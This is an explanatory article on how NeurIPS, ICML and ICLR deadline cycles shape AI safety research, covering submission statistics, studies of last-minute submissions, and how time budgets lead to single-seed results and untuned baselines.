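# Machine learning conference deadlines and the quality of AI safety papers

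## How do conference deadlines work, and how much safety research goes through them?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent, detect or understand harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Researchers publish much of it as short technical papers, many of which they write for three annual machine learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each conference has one submission deadline a year. Volunteer reviewers then read all the papers over the same few weeks or months, and authors learn the outcome on a date set in advance. The three deadlines and the review periods that follow them make up the deadline cycle.

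A fixed deadline can help researchers finish a project that would otherwise drag on. It can also leave them running their final experiments in the last week, trying each one only once, and skipping a comparison that would have taken another month. In safety work, these shortcuts could have practical consequences, since a company might rely on a published result when deciding whether a method for monitoring its AI is good enough to use.

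Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but those in machine learning, as in much of computer science, publish mainly at conferences. The usual explanation is speed. Journal reviewers can ask for revisions indefinitely, while a conference accepts or rejects a paper by an announced date, about thirteen weeks after the deadline at ICML 2026 and about twenty at NeurIPS 2026. Results in the field also become outdated quickly. Under the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), work that appeared online after 1 March, a little over nine weeks before the deadline, counts as simultaneous, so reviewers may not reject a submission because it compares badly with that work.

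The organisers of ICLR 2027 gave four reasons for reviewing papers: to pick out findings that deserve wide attention, to improve the work, to signal credibility to non-experts who make policy and business decisions, and to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Researchers who need an acceptance to help them get a job or funding have three main chances a year to earn one.

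### One paper's path

Suppose a hypothetical team has built a monitor, a small program that reads the internal activity of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and flags answers in which the model is deceiving the user. The team wants to publish its work in the main track of NeurIPS 2026, the part of the conference whose papers get full review and appear in the published proceedings.

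NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the abstract deadline at 4 May and the full-paper deadline at 6 May, both "anywhere on Earth", meaning midnight in the last time zone to reach it. Collecting abstracts early gives organisers a head start on matching papers to reviewers. At ICLR, reviewers use the abstracts alone to bid on papers they would like to read, and organisers delete placeholders. The list of authors also closes at the abstract deadline. The full paper can have up to nine pages of main text, plus references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, and its text can't be changed after the deadline. ICLR's guidelines for authors who uploaded the wrong version rule out any edit, "no matter how small".

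Those nine pages are mostly evidence. Suppose the team's main result is that the monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers. Training a monitor involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of its training examples. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices for one run. If the team trained the monitor once, 90% is a single-seed result. Two more runs with other seeds might have given 84% and 78%, for an average of 84% across the three runs.

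An *error bar* is a stated range showing how much a result would vary if the team repeated the experiment. With those three runs it could be 84% plus or minus 6 points, using the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. (A 95% confidence interval for the average of the same three runs would be far wider, about 15 points either way, so it matters that a paper states which kind of range it shows.)

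A *baseline* is an existing or simpler method that the team compares its own against. Here it might be a second language model that just reads the conversation and gives an opinion. Suppose this baseline catches 80%. The monitor then looks ten points better with a single seed but only four points better when averaged over three runs, and that four-point lead is smaller than the spread between runs. Baselines can also be thin, meaning weak, untuned or missing. If the team gave the second model a careless one-line instruction and never tried a better one, beating it would prove little.

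After the deadline, organisers desk-reject papers that break the rules, which means removing them without a full review. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions, partly because a check that year found papers citing publications that do not exist. Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers, who do not see the authors' names. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

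Before that decision, authors may reply to the reviews in a rebuttal, which often includes new experiments. A reviewer of the monitor paper, for example, might well ask for more seeds. NeurIPS gives authors up to 10,000 characters per review and lets them report new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper, and reviewers still base their recommendations on the original submission. The organisers say they want to spare authors a rushed revision. ICLR lets authors revise the paper throughout the discussion period and grants an extra page for new material. ICLR's 2027 dates gave authors from 5 to 18 November for this, and ICML's 2026 response and discussion period ran from 24 March to 7 April. Both periods last two weeks, so authors who need new runs to answer a reviewer face a second deadline, with much less time than they had for the first.

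NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September. When a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version with a tenth page, and the organisers expect them to act on the reviewers' comments. The published paper can therefore be better than the one the reviewers read. Most submissions are rejected, though, and many authors then send the rejected paper to the next conference. ICLR's guidelines allow this whether or not the paper has changed.

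During the twenty-week wait, the team can share the monitor by posting a *preprint*, a paper that authors put online before it has been peer reviewed, usually on the arXiv server. NeurIPS and ICLR permit this. Developers could therefore be using the monitor months before any reviewer has assessed the evidence for it.

The team could also send an early version to a workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a conference, where separate organisers choose the papers. A *workshop paper* is usually non-archival, meaning it does not count as a formal publication, so the team can present the monitor at a workshop on deceptive AI and still submit the same work to a main track. ICML (2026) hosted 44 workshops, and NeurIPS had 63 across its two sites in 2025. Workshops have their own deadlines, tied to the conference calendar. ICML suggested 24 April 2026 for workshop papers, twelve days before the NeurIPS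 deadline.

### From one decision to the next deadline

NeurIPS and ICLR forbid authors from having the same paper under review at two archival venues at once, so a team must wait for a decision or withdraw before trying another conference. The gap between one conference's decision and the next one's deadline therefore matters, and in 2026 these gaps were very small. For the previous round, ICLR's *Call for Papers* gave a planned decision date of 25 January. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, confirms the coming January deadline.

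| Decision | Next full-paper deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026: 25 January 2026 | ICML 2026: 28 January 2026 | 3 days |
| ICML 2026: 30 April 2026 | NeurIPS 2026: 6 May 2026 | 6 days |
| NeurIPS 2026: 24 September 2026 | ICLR 2027: 25 September 2026 | 1 day |
| ICLR 2027: 16 December 2026 | ICML 2027: 22 January 2027 | 37 days |

Three of the four gaps are shorter than a week, and the fourth is a little over five weeks. If ICML and NeurIPS both rejected a paper in 2026 and its authors resubmitted it each time, it would have spent 315 of the 322 days between 28 January and 16 December under review. Its authors would have had seven days in total to revise it between a final decision and the next submission.

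ICLR's abstract deadline was 18 September, six days before NeurIPS decisions came out, so a team waiting on NeurIPS had to register an abstract before it knew whether it would need to submit to ICLR. An earlier version of ICLR's guidelines had set the full-paper deadline at 16 September, which would have excluded any paper still under review at NeurIPS unless the team withdrew it.

These gaps make the schedule look somewhat tighter than it is. Authors see their reviews well before the decision, so those with bad reviews can start revising early. ICML's 2026 response period opened six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline, and ICLR released its 2026 reviews eleven weeks before ICML's deadline. Authors can also skip the next deadline, but then they have a long wait. The three 2026 deadlines and the January 2027 one are 14, 20 and 17 weeks apart, so a team that missed NeurIPS by a day in May had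 to wait until late September for the next of the three.

Other conferences fall in between, such as AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline was 28 July. ML Cloud, a computing service at the University of Tübingen, tracks the dates of about twenty events so that it can avoid regular maintenance near their deadlines. This is a small sign of how much deadlines affect when researchers work, though it isn't evidence about the quality of their papers.

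ICML lists 3 May 2027 as the provisional date for its next decisions, so the spring handover to NeurIPS may be tight again.

### How many papers arrive

According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), main-track submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, or 24.5%. ICML received 24,661 main-track submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552, about 27%. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions, and authors withdrew 5,042 of them, roughly a quarter, before a decision. It accepted 5,355, or 27.4% of the valid submissions and 39% of the papers that stayed in until the end.

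The newest figures are much larger but less official. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) put NeurIPS 2026 at around 40,000 submissions. Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared a post in which Denny Zhou, an AI researcher, reported more submissions than in all the conference's earlier years combined. These counts may include papers that organisers later remove, so they are not strictly comparable with the official totals. Even if many such papers are excluded, the number submitted for a single deadline has roughly doubled or more within a year.

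Raffel links the rise to AI agents that can now produce a plausible workshop-quality paper in a few hours. ICLR's organisers also point to growth in the field that began before such tools, and to a competitive job market that pushes established researchers to publish more. They responded by limiting how many papers one person may submit, and their call for papers asked experienced authors for their "slow science". Resubmissions also inflate the totals. A paper that ICML rejects and that is then submitted to NeurIPS is counted twice, so adding up the three conferences' submissions overstates the number of distinct papers in a year.

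### Safety's share of accepted papers

No conference publishes an official count of safety papers. The broadest available measure is a public 2026 dataset of all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. It labels 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

| Year | Safety's share | Classed as safety | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
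| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The compilers had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read each paper's title and abstract and assign the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subtopics and a score for how central safety was to it. The safety class is narrower than the everyday sense of "AI safety". For example, a paper on chatbots that invent facts would normally go in the truthfulness class. The compilers acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

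As safety became a more popular topic, some authors may have begun to describe work as safety research that they would have presented differently in 2019, and a classifier that uses only the abstract cannot easily detect the change. This relabeling could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of a 25-fold increase in share, particularly as the count went from 9 papers to 999.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest subtopic with 657 papers. Alignment training, the training of models to behave as intended, is second with 457. Together they make up nearly half the total.

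Most of the growth comes from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The compilers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a fixed list of safety groups, fellowships and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The search would have missed some links, so the true share is higher. Still, most safety papers at these conferences now seem to come from researchers in the wider machine learning field, who probably bring its working habits with them.

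The dataset leaves out rejected papers and workshop papers. If safety papers are accepted at the average rate, which nobody has measured, the 999 accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 imply roughly 3,700 submissions, some of them the same paper submitted twice. The dataset also can't be used to work out what fraction of all safety research goes through the three conferences, because that would require a count of safety research published elsewhere.

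### Routes without a conference deadline

Much safety research is published outside conferences. AI companies publish safety results as reports on their own websites, when they choose to. Researchers post findings on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment within hours and no editor has to approve the work. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) use rolling submission, so authors can submit a paper at any time and reviewers take it up as it arrives.

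Journal authors can still reach a conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal papers for presentation at its December meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. Submissions to TMLR have surged, as they have at the conferences, and in June 2026 the journal announced yearly limits on submissions per author.

A single project often takes several of these routes. The monitor team could write a forum post in February, present at a workshop in July, and also publish a main-track paper and a preprint. Company researchers combine routes too. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers in the dataset, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

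Some kinds of safety research hardly appear in the proceedings. The dataset has nine papers on control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result). Perhaps that work appears mainly in reports and forum posts. Each paper could have only one label, so the classifier may also have labelled some of it as a neighbouring topic, such as scheming and deception.

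## Do papers finished at the last minute turn out worse?

The theory blog Computational Complexity (2004) described computer science as "a deadline-driven field". The blogger wrote that most authors submitted on the last day, if not in the last hour or two. He credited deadlines with getting papers written, but said people wrote them quickly and often left them incomplete.

It is easy to confirm that authors rush before deadlines, but much harder to establish whether rushing makes their papers worse, because authors who finish early differ from those who finish late in many ways besides the time they had.

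### How tightly submissions bunch before a deadline

*Conference submission times*, by the machine learning researcher Iain Murray, tracks when papers were submitted to NeurIPS (then called NIPS) from 2003 to 2008. Authors forwarded Murray their receipts, each with a submission number and a time. If one receipt had number 800 at noon and another had number 900 at two o'clock, about a hundred papers had arrived in between. Submissions rose slowly for days, then sharply in the final hours. The record is imperfect because numbering did not always start at one, and server trouble blocked submissions in the last five to ten minutes before the 2008 deadline. Revised papers also kept their original numbers, so the times show only when each paper was first uploaded.

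Physicists have tried to describe such curves with a formula. Alfi, Parisi and Pietronero (2007), in *How People React to a Deadline*, looked at registrations for a statistical physics conference and proposed that the pressure to act is inversely proportional to the time left. If the deadline is at time T, the rate of registration at time t is

p(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant that depends on the total number of people. With ten days left the daily rate is C/10, and with two days left it is C/2. Adding up the rates from the day registration opens (time 0) gives the number registered so far:

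N(t) = C × ln(T / (T − t))

This number goes to infinity at the deadline, so Alfi and colleagues counted in whole days. Over a 60-day window, the total is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60), or about 4.68C. The last day contributes C, which is 21% of the total. Over a 30-day window, the last day's share is 25%.

Registering for a conference takes a few minutes, though, and people can back out. According to Backreaction's *Universal Scaling at Deadlines* (2007), a physics blog post on the same work, people paid the conference fee later than they registered, and the physicists had to add a term for people's tendency to put off what they can't undo.

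Papers bunch more tightly as well. Flandrin (2010), in *An Empirical Model for Electronic Submissions to Conferences*, collected arrival times from seven signal-processing conferences with between 402 and 3,903 submissions each. The physicists' formula fitted them poorly. Their rule of thumb for predicting the total (extend the early, straight part of the curve to the deadline and multiply by three) came out too low by a factor of almost three for the largest conference, ICASSP 2006. Flandrin replaced the formula with an S-shaped curve:

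N(t) = N_total × [1 − exp(−arctan(β(t − T)) − π/2)] / [1 − exp(−π)]

Here β, measured per day, sets how steep the rush is. The curve stays near zero long before the deadline, rises sharply around it and then levels off, since these organisers let some papers in late. Flandrin chose the formula because it fits the data and did not derive it from a theory of behaviour.

For ICASSP 2006 the best fit was β = 1.7. With that value, the formula gives 43% of papers submitted by one day before the deadline and 83% by the deadline, so 40% arrived in the last 24 hours, or 48% if latecomers are excluded. The deadline here is the one that fits best, which for ICASSP was about ten hours before the official one. Across the values of β that Flandrin found, from 1 to 2.6, the final day accounts for 26% to 51% of all papers.

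Flandrin also fitted Murray's NIPS data for 2005 and 2008. NIPS allowed no extensions, and the best-fitting values of β were between 6 and 8, well above those for the other seven conferences. With the corresponding deadline shifts, these values imply that roughly two-thirds of first uploads came in the final day.

Simple counts by organisers look similar. *Abstract submission pattern in 2011* (Batty, 2013) reported that 118 of 253 abstracts (47%) came in on the last day. In the blog post *Desk Rejected*, an organiser of a track at a 2013 software engineering conference wrote that the vast majority of authors submitted in the last 24 hours, one of them five minutes before the deadline.

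Even an early upload doesn't mean the authors have finished. In 2021, NeurIPS collected draft titles and abstracts a week before the papers, so every submission already had an entry when the papers were due. According to McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer's *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*, authors made more than 42,000 updates to 11,729 submissions, or about 3.6 each, in the 24 hours before the final deadline. Some would have been typo fixes, but others might have replaced a whole table of results.

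A team may finish its experiments a month early and still upload the paper on the last day, so computer use is a more direct sign of when people do the work than the upload date. In *A Green(er) World for A.I.*, Zhao, Frey and colleagues (2023) compared the monthly power consumption of MIT's SuperCloud, a computing cluster shared by researchers in several fields, with the number of conference deadlines in each month of 2020 and 2021. Their list covered about forty conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR but not ICML.

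Power use began to rise around March or April 2020, ahead of a concentration of deadlines in July, but the rise may have had little to do with conferences. The weather was warming over the same months, and cooling a cluster takes electricity. Zhao and colleagues found a nearly one-to-one relationship between monthly power use and outdoor temperature.

Early 2021 offers a better comparison. Temperatures were similar to those a year earlier, but power use rose much more steeply, again ahead of a run of deadlines. Zhao and colleagues describe the number of deadlines as the only difference between the two periods, which is hard to accept because the Covid-19 pandemic shut university campuses in March 2020 and changed a great deal about how researchers worked. They also call the analysis preliminary and say it does not show a definitive connection between conference dates and energy use. Twenty-four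 monthly figures from one cluster are too little data to show one. Heavy use of the cluster in the week before a deadline might mean that teams were scrambling for a first result, or that careful teams were repeating their runs.

### Acceptance rates for early and late submissions

If haste damages papers, those submitted last should do worse in review. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* Using ICLR's public review records from 2017 to 2025, they compared the outcomes of 28,086 submissions with how many days before the deadline each arrived. ICLR accepted 44.0% of the papers submitted at least seven days early, about 43% of last-minute papers and 38.9% of all papers. Jung and colleagues conclude that submission timing "strongly affects outcomes" and recommend that authors submit early to improve their chances.

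Their statistics support a much weaker claim. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of one quantity's variation that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| Outcome | Rank correlation with earliness | Linear correlation with earliness | Variation accounted for (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.3% |
| Mean review score | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.6% |
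| Disagreement among reviewers | 0.002 | −0.037 | 0.1% |

All of these except the rank correlation for disagreement are statistically significant, but with 28,086 papers, even a tiny relationship is. A paper's submission time is almost no help in predicting whether ICLR accepted it.

A tiny share of the variation can still matter to authors when the outcome is a yes or a no. Jung and colleagues also compared papers from the final day with papers submitted one to 14 days early, and the final-day papers did worse. They report the test statistic but not the size of the gap, which can be estimated from it. The gap would be about 5 percentage points if the two groups were equal in size and together held nearly all the papers, or about 8 points if nine papers in ten came on the final day. A 5-point gap would matter to a team choosing when to submit, if submitting early caused it.

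This gap doesn't fit the headline rates, which differ by only one percentage point. Both of those rates are also well above the overall 38.9%, so some other papers must have done much worse. If the early and last-minute groups made up 70% of submissions, for example, the remaining 30% would need an acceptance rate of about 29% to bring the average down to 38.9%. If those were the papers submitted between one and seven days early, the worst time to submit would be a few days before the deadline, but the comparison with the final day suggests the opposite. Perhaps "last-minute" refers only to the last few hours, and papers from earlier on the final day did worse. Jung and colleagues don't state the cutoff they used.

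The reported tests pool all nine years, which could also distort the result. In the data, ICLR accepted 31% of papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025, and 2025 supplies about 30% of the sample. If authors in 2025 also tended to create their submissions earlier, perhaps because the rules or the software had changed, pooling would produce a link between earliness and acceptance even if there was none within any year.

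Jung and colleagues used "submission and deadline timestamps" from OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviews, but didn't specify which submission timestamp. OpenReview records both when an entry was created and when it was last changed. The creation date seems more likely, because ICLR authors revise their papers during the discussion period, weeks after the deadline, which makes the date of the last change a poor choice. But when an entry is created, it may consist of only a title and a draft abstract.

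An abstract deadline makes it even harder to tell from an entry's creation date when a paper was finished. ICLR's 2027 schedule set the abstract deadline exactly seven days before the full-paper deadline. Under that schedule, measuring from an entry's creation to the full-paper deadline would class every submission as at least seven days early, including papers whose experiments were still running on the final night. Measuring to the abstract deadline instead would show which teams were organised enough to register early, but not when they finished their papers.

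Not all of these problems exaggerate the effect. Jung and colleagues left out withdrawn papers, and authors often withdraw after poor reviews. If hurried papers get poor reviews more often, removing the withdrawn ones makes the late group look better than it was. Noise matters too. The timestamp is a crude measure of haste, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so any real relationship would look weaker than it is. The usual formula is

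observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of timing × reliability of scores)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects the thing it is meant to capture. Suppose it is 0.25 for the timestamp and 0.4 for the scores. A true correlation of 0.25 between unhurried work and quality would then appear as 0.08, which is about what Jung and colleagues found for review scores. Those reliabilities are invented for illustration, but they show that a weak correlation here doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

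A more basic problem with comparing late papers to early ones is that, if most authors work up to the deadline, the late group includes nearly everyone and the early group is small and unusual. If a deadline made every paper slightly worse, including the early ones, the difference between the groups would not show it.

### Papers that had been public for months

Another approach is to look at papers that were clearly not written in the final week, because a version was already online. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) did this with ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020, sorting papers by how long they had been public before the deadline. Papers that had been online for more than three months had higher acceptance rates and average scores than newer ones in all four years. Tran and colleagues think many were resubmissions that another conference had rejected,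 but they inferred this from the dates and did not have the papers' histories. The data are also old for this field, as ICLR had 2,560 submissions in 2020, about an eighth of the 2026 number.

Extra time for revision may well explain part of this finding, but the finding doesn't prove that time improves papers. A team with three more months can run the comparison it skipped, fix mistakes that readers point out and respond to the previous reviewers.

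Selection could produce the same pattern without any paper getting better. Authors are more likely to resubmit a rejected paper if they believe in it, so the weak ones drop out and those resubmitted three months later are better on average than a fresh batch. Similarly, a well-run group with plenty of computing power may both finish early and write good papers, so an extra month might not help a struggling project. Selection can also work in the other direction, since ambitious teams may use every available hour on a strong paper, which might help explain why the last-minute group at ICLR did so well.

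Reviewers can also find out who wrote a paper if it is already public. Tran and colleagues looked at submissions that were on arXiv during the 2020 review period and compared acceptance among papers with the same review scores. For papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, being on arXiv was associated with an acceptance advantage equivalent to 0.67 points on the average review score. For institutions outside the top ten, the advantage was equivalent to 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Part of the benefit of being online early may therefore come from the institution's reputation.

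Jung and colleagues found that papers posted to arXiv at the time of submission or later had an acceptance rate about 6.4 points higher than those posted earlier, which seems to conflict with all this. But the later group would include any papers that were posted because they had been accepted, so the result is weak evidence about whether early work is better.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried more carefully to separate selection from effect when they studied whether posting a preprint before review helps a paper get into ICLR. Using submissions from 2018 to 2022, they paired each of 1,486 early-posted papers with one that was not posted early but was similar on 18 characteristics, such as topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions. The early-posted papers still had an acceptance rate roughly 10 points higher. However, they also drew about 2.13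 times as many citations in the three years after they first appeared, which suggests that they were different kinds of papers to begin with.

To remove that difference, Elazar and colleagues used citations as a *negative control outcome*: something that should depend on a paper's quality but not on whether its authors posted it early. They counted citations from each paper's own first appearance, so early papers didn't get extra time. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

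effect = (acceptance rate, early − acceptance rate, others) − (share highly cited, early − share highly cited, others)

Suppose ICLR accepts 50% of early papers and 40% of the others, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 32% of early papers and 25% of the others become highly cited, a gap of 7 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 3 points that quality, as measured by citations, doesn't explain.

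Elazar and colleagues did this in nine ways, varying the citation period and the threshold for "highly cited". The effect was below 4 points in seven. The two versions they considered among the most convincing used three years of citations and the strictest thresholds. They gave effects of −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither reliably different from zero.

This matters for the question of haste because it shows how large a gap selection can create. Most of a 10-point advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality, and Jung and colleagues made no such adjustment to their much smaller gap. However, the method assumes that early posting doesn't itself attract citations, which nobody can check directly. The study also counted papers as early if they were posted before the *reviewing* deadline, even if the team had finished just before the submission deadline and posted the next morning.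 It is therefore better at separating the effect of quality from that of publicity than from that of time.

Acceptance rates can vary with submission date even where there is no conference deadline. *Correlations between submission and acceptance of papers in peer review journals* (2019) includes monthly figures for the journal *Entropy* from 2014 to 2016. December had the most submissions and the lowest acceptance rate. Authors may have been rushing to finish before the end of the year, or different people may submit in December, and the monthly figures fit either explanation.

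Extended deadlines would give a cleaner test, because everyone gets the extra time, however well organised they are. In Flandrin's data, three conferences postponed their deadlines by between three days and a week, announcing the change shortly before the original date. The total number of submissions hardly changed. The rush moved to the new deadline, and for one conference the same value of β fitted both deadlines, as if authors had paused for a week and then carried on. Flandrin advised organisers that extensions achieve little, unless they believe more time leads to better-written papers. Arrival times can't show whether it does; someone would have to compare drafts from before the extension with the submitted versions.

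### What acceptance leaves out

Even a perfect study of acceptance wouldn't directly measure whether a paper's results are reliable, which is what matters to someone using the research. Reviewers judge whether a paper is new, clear and convincing, but they usually don't rerun the experiments, so a paper can pass review with a bug in its code or a result that would disappear with a different random seed.

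Haste might even help such a paper. The hypothetical team's monitor did better in its first run than it did on average over three, so if the team runs out of time after the first run, it submits the more impressive number. A reviewer who asks for error bars may mark the paper down, but one who doesn't will see a bigger lead over the baseline than the careful version would have shown. The hurried paper is then less reliable but more likely to be accepted. A weak link between late submission and rejection is what one would expect if reviewers caught some hurried papers and rewarded others.

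Citations give a second measure, but they aren't a good substitute for correctness, because a flawed paper can collect plenty of them from people trying to build on it or refute it. Tran and colleagues compared the review scores of ICLR 2020 papers with how quickly the papers gathered citations. The rank correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, but much of that came from accepted papers getting more attention. It was only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters (the ordinary form of acceptance) and 0.22 among those rejected or withdrawn. So reviewers and later readers seem to value rather different things, and neither review scores nor citations measure how many mistakes a paper contains.

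A study of errors would be more informative. Researchers could rerun the code of accepted papers with known histories, using new seeds and properly tuned baselines, and check whether the claimed improvements shrink more in papers put together in the last week. They would need a better record of timing than an upload date, such as logs of when each experiment ran. Selection would also be a problem, since authors who keep good logs and release working code are probably more careful than most. In Jung and colleagues' data, papers with code, data or other supplementary material had an acceptance rate of 44%, against 33% for the rest. That gap is far bigger than the one-point difference between early and last-minute papers, and it presumably reflects the kind of team as much as the material itself.

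Any argument about safety papers has to rest on inference from machine learning as a whole, because Jung et al., Tran et al. and Elazar et al. all studied ICLR submissions in general and none of them reported timing effects for safety work. Elazar et al. did sort papers by topic, and two of the topics are close to safety. Authors posted 19% of papers on robustness and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) before review, and the same share of papers on interpretability and uncertainty, compared with 17% of all papers. Researchers in these areas therefore posted before review about as often as everyone else at the conference. However, most of those papers date from before the rapid growth in safety research after 2023, and people who have joined the field since then may work differently.

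## How does a fixed date lead to single seeds and thin baselines?

Because we can't tell from upload times which experiments a team left out, we can use a simple budget to work out which ones a team short of time is likely to skip. Basic statistics then let us estimate how far each omission could move the result.

A deadline limits how many days a team has left. If the team has a fixed number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which researchers train most models), the deadline also limits how much computing it can do, which researchers often measure in GPU-days (one GPU running for a day). Teams with money can rent more chips, but many academics share a cluster with colleagues who are working towards the same deadline. Lee (2018), in *Submit to journals*, described shared machines as strained in the weeks before a major deadline and little used in the weeks after. According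 to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a National Science Foundation workshop report, AI researchers see shared national computers as potentially unreliable near deadlines. Some groups that pool their machines use the conference calendar to decide whose work runs first.

### A two-week budget

Suppose the team with the deception monitor has eight GPUs and 14 days, or 112 GPU-days. It wants to compare four methods (its monitor and three baselines) on three language models. One run, meaning one method on one model with one seed, takes two GPU-days. The cost of the comparison is

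GPU-days = methods × models × seeds × GPU-days per run

Running five seeds would take 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 GPU-days, eight more than the team has. Running one seed would take 24, leaving 88 for *tuning*, which means trying different settings, such as how far each training step adjusts the model, and keeping the ones that work best.

| Seeds per method | GPU-days for the comparison | GPU-days left | Runs left for tuning |
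|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 short | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 88 | 44 |

The order in which the team works determines what it drops. It has to get the monitor working first, since there is no point in measuring the spread of a method that doesn't work. Then it needs one complete set of results, without which it has no paper. Extra seeds, baseline tuning and checks for bugs come last. This order is sensible, but it means that the team makes up for delays by cutting these last items rather than its headline result. If a bug stops work for four days, the team loses 32 GPU-days, which is enough for 16 runs, while an extra seed for every method on every model takes only 12 runs.

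Teams tend to spend the spare runs on their own method. Tuning the monitor might raise the headline number, while tuning a baseline can only shrink the monitor's lead, and extra seeds might show that the lead was luck. A team doesn't have to be dishonest to put all 44 runs into its own method, since that is the part it cares about and probably the part that still looks unfinished.

### How often one seed picks the wrong method

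Suppose the monitor really is 1 point better than its closest rival, and repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team runs each method with n seeds and calls the one with the higher average the winner. Luck affects both averages, so the gap between them is noisier than either one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give the general rule, which is that the squares of the two standard deviations add up. For two averages of n runs each, the gap then has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/n). If the results follow a bell curve,

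P(worse method wins) = Φ(−(δ/σ) × √(n/2))

where δ is the true gap, σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With one seed this is Φ(−0.35), or 36%. It falls to 27% with three seeds, 21% with five and 6% with twenty. Going from one seed to five would cost this team another 96 GPU-days, most of its budget, and it would still pick the wrong method about one time in five.

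Showing that a gap is real takes more runs than picking the likelier winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), works out how many seeds each method needs when the run-to-run standard deviation is about 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures match a common statistical standard, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which comes to roughly

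n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

By that standard the monitor team would need 63 seeds per method.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) also showed the problem with real runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked like they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). In a similar demonstration by Colas and colleagues, two algorithms that perform the same appeared to differ significantly after five seeds each (p = 0.031). When there is no real difference, a correctly used test at the usual 5% threshold still finds one about once in twenty tries, so the second example illustrates the risk but doesn't measure how often it happens.

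Very small samples can also produce error bars that are too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the methods' error bars overlapped for most of training and their ranking remained unclear. In two other cases, on the Reacher Reach and Point Push tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, and the next 17 contradicted them. A reader who saw only the three-seed error bars would have trusted them more than wider, more accurate ones.

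### What an untuned baseline adds to the lead

Now suppose the team tries ten settings for its monitor, one run each, and reports the best, but runs the baseline only once. Suppose also that the baseline and all ten settings are equally good, so any difference between runs is luck. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the monitor will appear to lead by about 3 points on average, even though it is no better than the baseline.

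Ten of the eleven equally good runs belong to the monitor, and each run is equally likely to score highest, so the monitor appears to win 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. Even a monitor that was actually 1 point worse than the baseline would appear about 2 points better on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a more general formula for this kind of bias and also notes that when models are equally good, the whole premium comes from picking the winner.

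The team could remove the false lead by rerunning the winning settings with fresh seeds, or reduce it by giving the baseline ten tries as well. Both require extra runs at the end of the schedule, when the team has the fewest to spare.

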